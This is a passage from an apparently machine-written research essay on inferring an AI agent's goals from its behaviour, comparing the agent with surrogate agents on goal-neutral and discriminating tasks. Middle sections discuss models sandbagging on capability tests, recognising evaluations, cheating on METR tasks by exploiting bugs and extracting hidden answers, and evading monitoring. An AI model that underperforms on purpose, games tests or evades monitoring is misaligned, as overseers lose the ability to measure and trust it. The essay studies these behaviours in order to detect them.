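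Real agents come close to this on tasks that are far too hard for them. If a random policy succeeds 2% of the time and full use of the agent's ability would succeed 4% of the time, a one-percentage-point change in the agent's success rate changes its goal-directedness by 0.5. Investigators should therefore measure effort on tasks that the agent can do reasonably well. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a more serious problem for claims to have found what an agent wants than for comparisons of its effort on two sets of tasks.

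### When effort depends on the goal

Goal-neutral tasks are meant to measure skill separately from goals, but an agent tries harder for what it values more. If the target cares only slightly about the coin, it may play carelessly even on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end. Its score then depends on its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and both aims conflict with measuring each block ten times. A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing an aim missing from the list of candidate goals.

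Investigators can test whether effort affects the target agent's score by varying the stated stakes on neutral tasks. They run the same tasks with a message that the result matters a great deal, with a message that it matters little, and with no message. If the score changes, it partly measured effort.

Everitt's group ran a small test of this kind with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. The model did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, with the largest differences at five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measured abilities would have allowed, so the stated stakes explain only part of the shortfall.

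Suppose a target completes 60 of 100 neutral tasks with no message, 75 when the stakes are high and 45 when they are low. The surrogates' agreement with it will probably change too. Investigators should calculate a trust weight at each level of stakes and use the one whose stakes best match those of the discriminating tasks, or the lowest weight if they don't know which level matches. If the target completes about 60 tasks in every condition, it is either already doing its best or ignoring the messages. A goal-directedness value near 1 suggests full effort, while 0.6 suggests that something other than the stated stakes is holding the agent back.

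The messages should refer to completing the whole task. Telling the agent that the coin is valuable would make the task more attractive under one candidate goal than under the other, so the task would no longer be neutral. The test also needs an agent that understands instructions, which rules out the CoinRun agents.

### Holding back and recognising tests

High stakes can also lower a score. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions underperformed more readily when told to. The targets most likely to be stronger than their surrogates may therefore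 also be the most able to hide their ability.

If a target is more capable than the surrogate but holds back on the neutral tasks, the competence gap will look smaller than it is. Suppose the target could complete 90% of the tasks and the surrogate completes 70%. If the target holds back and completes 75%, investigators will measure a gap of 5 points instead of 20 and rely too much on the surrogate. If it completes only 60%, the surrogate will appear more capable than the target. When the target later takes a skilled route on a discriminating task, investigators may attribute the route to a different goal instead of to its greater skill.

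A model that recognises tests could hold back only when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

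This measures whether models can recognise a test when someone asks, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether they act on it is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, doing so has little effect on their behaviour. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention being tested sometimes made it more likely to misbehave. Neither finding is about scores on tests of skill.

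Investigators can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, at least one layer carried a signal that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts showed no sign of recognising a test. The signal may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and casual conversations. Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

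Goal inference tests the target on both neutral and discriminating tasks. Holding back equally on both causes little trouble, but a target that can tell them apart could hold back on only one kind. To check whether it can, investigators can adapt the method of Li and colleagues and ask a separate copy of the target to sort the tasks. If the copy does no better than chance, selective underperformance is less likely. If it sorts them easily, investigators should redesign the neutral tasks to look more like the discriminating ones.

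*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains why very low scores can also be informative. Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions should score near chance, so someone who scores well below chance probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use this to detect people who exaggerate their impairments. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the right ones. A score near chance therefore doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

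### High scores by unintended means

An agent can also score higher because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, which guessed that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model could get around the test by using the same reasoning ability that the test was meant to measure.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a similar problem on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that task length is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task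 forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| Scoring of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
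| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

Suppose a target makes 100 attempts at neutral tasks, succeeding honestly in 50, failing honestly in 20 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 71% if investigators leave those attempts out. If investigators have detected all the cheating, the target's success rate without cheating is between 50% and 80%, so a surrogate that completes 65% could be up to 15 points stronger or weaker than the target. The 71% figure assumes that the target would have succeeded as often on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when tasks are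 hard to complete honestly.

Cheating also shows that the task was not goal-neutral. An agent that wants to complete the task and one that wants a high score should behave the same way only if doing the work is the only way to get the score. A loophole gives them reason to behave differently, so the task can help distinguish the two goals. Investigators should add achieving a high score to their list of possible goals and move the cheating runs out of the skill benchmark. They should interpret those runs cautiously, because METR believes the prompt and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. Honest runs are also ambiguous, since an agent that wants the score may have missed the loophole.

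The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the target and the surrogates again. If that isn't possible, investigators can calculate the gap twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success, and use a trust weight low enough for both results. They also need to read the records of successful runs, because they can't tell an honest success from cheating by an automatic score alone. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising a model for exploiting loopholes during training reduces the behaviour without eliminating it, and that models can learn to evade monitoring instead. METR likewise says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible problems.

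### A shortage of long tasks

When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimates of 71 and 270 hours therefore extrapolate beyond the longest tasks. A goal-neutral benchmark for such a system would be even harder to build, because its tasks must also have no loopholes and prescribe the same behaviour for every candidate goal.

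Short tasks are a poor substitute for long projects. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 40 independent one-hour steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that completes 99% of such steps will finish 67% of projects, while one that completes 98% will finish only 45%, so a 1-point gap on short tasks becomes a 22-point gap on long ones. To estimate a success rate of about 98.5% to within half a percentage point, investigators would need more than 2,000 one-hour tasks. Predicting project success from short tasks also assumes that an agent works as carefully in a long project as in a short task, and most of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested did not work that way.

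However, investigators don't need to know a target's time horizon to infer its goal. They need to compare the target with its surrogates on neutral tasks of the same length as the tasks that distinguish between candidate goals. If two candidate goals prescribe different behaviour within an hour, an hour is long enough for both kinds of task.

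## What the measured gap can and cannot show about the goal

Investigators measure the competence gap on tasks where the candidate goals coincide, then apply it to tasks where the goals diverge. This assumes that the target agent plans equally well on both kinds of task. More neutral tasks of the usual kind can't test this assumption, because the goals never diverge on them.

We can write the planner as a function $p(G,x)$, the behaviour it produces for goal $G$ on task $x$. If the target's real goal is $G^*$, neutral tasks reveal $p(G^*,x)$ only for those tasks. To choose between the coin (goal $C$) and the right-hand end (goal $R$), investigators need both $p(C,x)$ and $p(R,x)$ on tasks that discriminate between the two goals. The target has only one goal, so investigators can observe at most one of these behaviours from it.

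### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine an agent's reward function, even if the observer knows the agent's complete policy. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore its reward function and always output the observed policy. An agent that runs past every coin could therefore have goal C if its planner is bad enough.

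A short list of candidate goals is no protection, because the result holds for each goal on the list. The obvious next step is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the paper's main result is that this doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They find three absurd pairs that are always among the simplest:

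- a planner that ignores its reward function and outputs the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

Any pair of planner and goal that fits the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. Each absurd pair adds only a few lines to that shortest description. Every sensible pair also has a counterpart with both the goal and the planner reversed. For example, an agent that wants to avoid coins and reliably does the opposite of what it wants will behave identically to an agent that wants coins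 and is good at getting them. Describing the reversed pair takes little more than adding two minus signs to the description of the sensible one.

The paper also argues that a sensible account of a person is longer than the absurd ones, because it must include the exact strength of every bias. This part is a conjecture supported by evidence about people, and it may well fail for a trained agent with a simple reward and a simple search program. But the proven part already shows that the sensible explanation can at best tie with the absurd ones on length. Penalising slow programs doesn't break the tie, because the planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy does. A suitable programming language would break it, but only because whoever chose the language had built the answer into it.

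Surrogates rule out absurd planners, since investigators build surrogates to respond to their goals and can check that they do. In doing so, investigators rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is a belief about which planners or rewards are reasonable. Observation can't supply that belief.

### Skill that depends on the goal

Suppose the target's goal is the coin, but it recognises a coin only against the end wall, where every coin was in training. It plays perfectly on neutral levels. On other levels it fails to detect the coin and keeps running right, towards the usual place for coins. An agent with goal R, reaching the right-hand end, would do exactly the same. The coin-seeker is not an absurd hypothesis, and no score on any of these levels can distinguish it from the agent with goal R.

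Milder cases also matter. In the first section's example, the surrogate for C gets the coin on 95% of discriminating levels and the surrogate for R gets it by accident on 55%. Suppose a target with goal C matches its surrogate on neutral levels, so investigators apply no discount. If it gets the coin on a share $h$ of discriminating levels, the log odds for C change on average by

$$h\ln\frac{0.95}{0.55} - (1-h)\ln\frac{0.45}{0.05}$$

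per level. This is positive only if $h$ is above about 80%. A target that is worse at detours than at running right, and gets the coin on 75% of these levels, will push the odds towards the wrong goal, and further the more levels it plays.

The assumption that excludes such cases is that the competence gap depends only on a task's demands:

$$\text{gap}(G,x) = g\big(d_G(x)\big)$$

Here $d_G(x)$ is the list of demands on the route that goal $G$ prescribes, and $g$ is assumed to be the same function for every goal, whether or not the goals diverge. The coin-seeker with bad eyesight seems to violate this assumption. Investigators could keep it by adding "recognising a coin away from the wall" to the list of demands, but ordinary neutral levels don't test that demand. The assumption is also doubtful in general, because an agent gets most of its practice on the routes that its training rewarded.

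### Testing whether skill carries over

An agent with a fixed goal shows the planner's output for a single goal. Investigators can learn more by varying the goal, as Shah and colleagues did when they learned planners from tasks with known rewards. If the target is a language-model agent, investigators can instruct it to pursue each candidate goal in turn, on neutral and discriminating levels alike, and compare it with surrogates for the same goals. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

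| Instruction | Coin's position | Target succeeds | Surrogate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Right-hand end | 92% | 95% |
| Get the coin | Elsewhere | 70% | 95% |
| Reach the end | Right-hand end | 93% | 96% |
| Reach the end | Elsewhere | 91% | 95% |

The gap is 3 or 4 points everywhere except when the target has to fetch a coin from elsewhere, where it is 25 points. An investigator who had only the neutral results would have trusted both surrogates, but the prediction for C is much too confident. If 70% replaces its 95%, a missed coin multiplies the odds for R by 1.5 instead of 9.

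Success at fetching coins is easier to interpret than failure. If the target fetches them from anywhere when told to, it can evidently see and reach them. If it often fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have goal R and keep heading for the end instead. Instructions also make it possible to test for the mirror-image planner, which always does the opposite of what it aims for and so should collect coins when told to avoid them.

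All this assumes that the agent uses the same planner for an assigned goal as for its own. But it may try harder when somebody has just given it an instruction, so investigators also need evidence that doesn't depend on instructions.

One option is to make the coin useful for both goals. If a locked door blocks the right-hand end and only the coin opens it, an agent with goal R also has to fetch the coin, wherever it is. The level is then neutral until the agent picks up the coin, and it tests the detour that ordinary neutral levels leave out. However, the agent needs to understand the door, and a CoinRun network that has never encountered one would fail for reasons unrelated to coins.

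Investigators can also use the target's training procedure to train sister agents with known goals. They can then measure the gap for these agents on discriminating levels as well as neutral ones, and see how often a small gap on neutral levels accompanies a large gap on discriminating ones. However, training an agent to pursue scattered coins also gives it practice at fetching them, so the sister agents may transfer their skill better than the target does.

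Examining the agent's internals might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and expect him to because he seems confident. These opposite goals produce the same action, but investigators could tell them apart if her decision procedure showed whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. In a network, they could check whether anything tracks the coin when it is away from the wall. As Armstrong and Mindermann warn, this works only if the investigators are right about what the internal variables mean.

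### How much error a small gap allows

Suppose skill carries over, but only roughly. We would then want a small error in the surrogate to cause at most a small error in the inferred goal. Hong and colleagues prove one theorem that counts against this and one that supports it.

The negative theorem applies to any environment with continuous actions. For any assumed policy, any set of recorded actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a real policy that stays within the tolerance of the assumed one in every state and for every reward function, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. If the agent follows this real policy, the observer's squared error about the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 0 rewards low numbers, and one near 1 rewards high numbers. The real parameter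 is near 0, but the agent greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, so an observer who sees it pick 1 infers a parameter near 1. This inference is about as wrong as it can be, even though the interval is so small that the real and assumed policies hardly differ overall.

This construction puts the error on exactly the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Such a placement is more plausible in goal inference, because investigators pick the levels on which the surrogates disagree most. In the case of the fast route past the coin, a surrogate's error fell on the levels the investigators had chosen, without an adversary placing it there.

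Under strong log-concavity, the positive theorem in the first section bounds the expected squared error by $2/c$ times the average KL divergence over the states the agent visits. For two goals, the parameter can be the weight on the coin, from 0 for pure R to 1 for pure C. If $c$ is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. The probability of an error of 0.5 or more, enough to favour the wrong goal, is then at most 0.04/0.25, or 16%. With a divergence of 0.1, the same calculation gives 160%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the probability of such an error.

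The average divergence has to cover the states that the data come from, and data that can separate C from R come from discriminating tasks. A surrogate might have an average divergence of 0.01 on neutral levels but give a probability of only 0.05 to an action the target always takes on levels with the coin elsewhere. The divergence there is about 3, and the neutral average doesn't include it.

Investigators also can't apply the theorem to the neutral tasks. Strong log-concavity requires the log-likelihood of the agent's actions to curve as the reward parameter changes. If the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, the log-likelihood is flat, no positive $c$ exists, and $2/c$ has no upper limit. So the bound can hold only on tasks where the agent's behavior depends on its goal, and investigators can't measure the divergence on those tasks because they don't know whether a disagreement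 comes from skill or from the goal.

The paper's experiments are encouraging within the same limits. In small grid worlds, simulated agents chose between a nearby square worth 1 and a more distant one worth 3, and 30% of their moves went in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated this randomness and others overvalued the near future. In both cases, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also built a policy that imitates ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and moved the observer's model towards it in steps. As the model improved, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. This is good evidence for improving surrogates. But the researchers knew the true reward and measured the divergence on the same tasks from which they inferred it, so they did not test whether a measurement from one kind of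 task applies to another.

The assumption of strong log-concavity can also fail. In a three-by-three grid from the paper, going up is optimal when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the same move can serve two quite different goals. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

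### The worst case over all goals

Skalse and Abate object that this theorem measures error by the distance between rewards, which can be a poor guide to how they affect behaviour. Rewards of 100 and 1 for the coin are far apart but rank all policies in the same order, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but make the agent seek coins in one case and avoid them in the other. They also object that the theorem requires a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that Hong's group leaves strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. The objection about distance is weaker when the parameter only weighs two fixed goals against each other, but neutral tasks strengthen the objection about a single best fit, because every candidate fits them.

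Their own results use the distance from the second section, which reaches 1 when two reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. The distance between almost all pairs is close to 0.5, so an inferred reward function that far from the true one is about as useful as one picked at random.

They prove that if a planner's policy changes continuously with the reward function, some pairs of reward functions with almost opposite rankings produce arbitrarily similar policies. For example, a Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$ and two moves that values the left move 0.001 more than the right picks left 50.025% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference picks left 49.975% of the time. An observer with a very slightly wrong model could easily confuse the two agents.

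A slightly wrong discount rate is as bad. However small the mistake, the inferred reward function can end up at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount rate. If the lit room from the second section has a potential of 1,000, the adjustment makes no difference to an agent with a discount rate of 0.9. But an agent with a rate of 0.89 gains 10 on every quick visit, as much as it would get from ten coins worth 1 each. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer who is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions. But a wrong $\beta$ does not change the inferred ranking, provided that the agent really is a Boltzmann agent and the observer knows its policy exactly.

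These results concern the worst case among all reward functions, and a short list excludes most of the troublesome ones. A list that contains only C and R includes neither the nearly indifferent agent nor the room with a potential of 1,000. Investigators can calculate the margin for such a list directly. If the surrogates for C and R make the detour on 95% and 5% of levels, their predictions are 90 points apart, and the nearer surrogate is the right one as long as the target's rate is within 45 points of the surrogate for its true goal. That margin is generous, though a target with goal R that always takes the fast route past the coin falls far outside it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions for this reason, but they point out that the set must include the true one. The margin also applies to behaviour on discriminating levels, so a small gap on neutral tasks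 is evidence that the target falls within it only if skill carries over from those tasks to the discriminating levels.

### Predicting the agent somewhere new

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the familiar environment.

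In their example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two possible values, and 40% of the observed patients have the value $z$. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. The system then has to treat people who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at $z$.

For the 40% who would have had that value anyway, nothing changes. For the other 60%, nobody has seen either treatment work or fail at $z$, so the system could believe anything. It may expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in anywhere from 20% to 80%. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1, in the system's own estimation, is therefore

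$$\Delta_{\min} = P_1(z, Y{=}1) + P_0(z, Y{=}0) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4$$

where $Y=1$ is a good outcome, $Y=0$ is a bad one, and $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the shares of all patients under each treatment. The largest possible advantage is 0.8. Since the range includes both signs, the observer can't rule out either treatment, despite knowing what the system wants and that it wants it competently.

Suppose instead that 90% of the observed patients had the value $z$, and that 80% of these did well on treatment 1 and 30% on treatment 0. The minimum would then be 0.72 + 0.63 − 1 = 0.35, so the observer could be sure the system would choose treatment 1. The guarantee therefore depends on how much of the new environment the observer has already seen in the old one.

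Investigators can use such bounds to infer the target's goal by testing one candidate at a time, because each hypothesis specifies the utility. If an agent with goal C would certainly not run past a coin, and the target does, then the target does not have goal C. But if the coin is always at the right-hand end of the levels investigators have seen, they have not observed the conditions on discriminating levels, and the bound falls to −1, its lowest possible value. An agent with goal C might believe that running right always leads to the coin, whatever the screen shows, and no ordinary neutral level would contradict that belief. This agent is like the coin-seeker with bad eyesight, except that it has a false belief instead of faulty vision.

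Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs can be off by up to 0.1, the range in the medical example widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. Any preference is possible if the system pursues a proxy whose relation to the measured outcome is unknown, or if an unspecified part of the environment has changed in an unknown way. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range, which is a reason to include neutral levels as unusual as the one with the locked door.

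### Two readings of these results

These results could be read as showing that behavioural goal inference can't work. Each identifies a premise that no amount of behaviour can establish, and testing that premise requires another of the same kind. For example, instructing the target to fetch coins tests its skill at fetching them on instruction. A planner could be good at that but bad at fetching coins for its own purposes, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies. A target that recognises tests might even have a reason to plan this way.

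The other reading is that the results show which assumptions investigators have to test. Armstrong and Mindermann lean toward this reading. They see no reason for despair, and observe that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, which is possible only because people share assumptions beyond simplicity. Investigators can also test an AI agent in ways they can't test a person, such as retraining it with another goal or running it thousands of times from the same state. The regress is real, but each test makes the surviving alternatives more contrived. After enough tests, anyone who still claimed that the target wants coins would have to suppose that it can fetch them when told to or when they open doors, but fails to see them only when it wants them for their own sake.

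The second reading seems better for a conditional claim, such as that R explains the behaviour better than C if skill carries over, but the first is correct for any claim to have inferred the goal from behaviour alone. Investigators can quantify the difference by adding the coin-seeker with bad eyesight as a hypothesis, C′. Suppose they start with probabilities of 0.5 for R, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for C′. After the target has run past coins on enough levels, C is practically ruled out, and the probability of R is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. More levels of the same sort can't raise it, because R and C′ predict the same behaviour on all of them.

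Then they instruct the target to fetch coins, and it does so almost every time. If an agent with goal R would certainly do this, and they estimate that one in five agents with goal C′ would, the odds of R over C′ rise from 5:1 to 25:1, and the probability of R rises to 96%. The one-in-five estimate is a judgement, and the obvious way to check it is to test sister agents with known goals.
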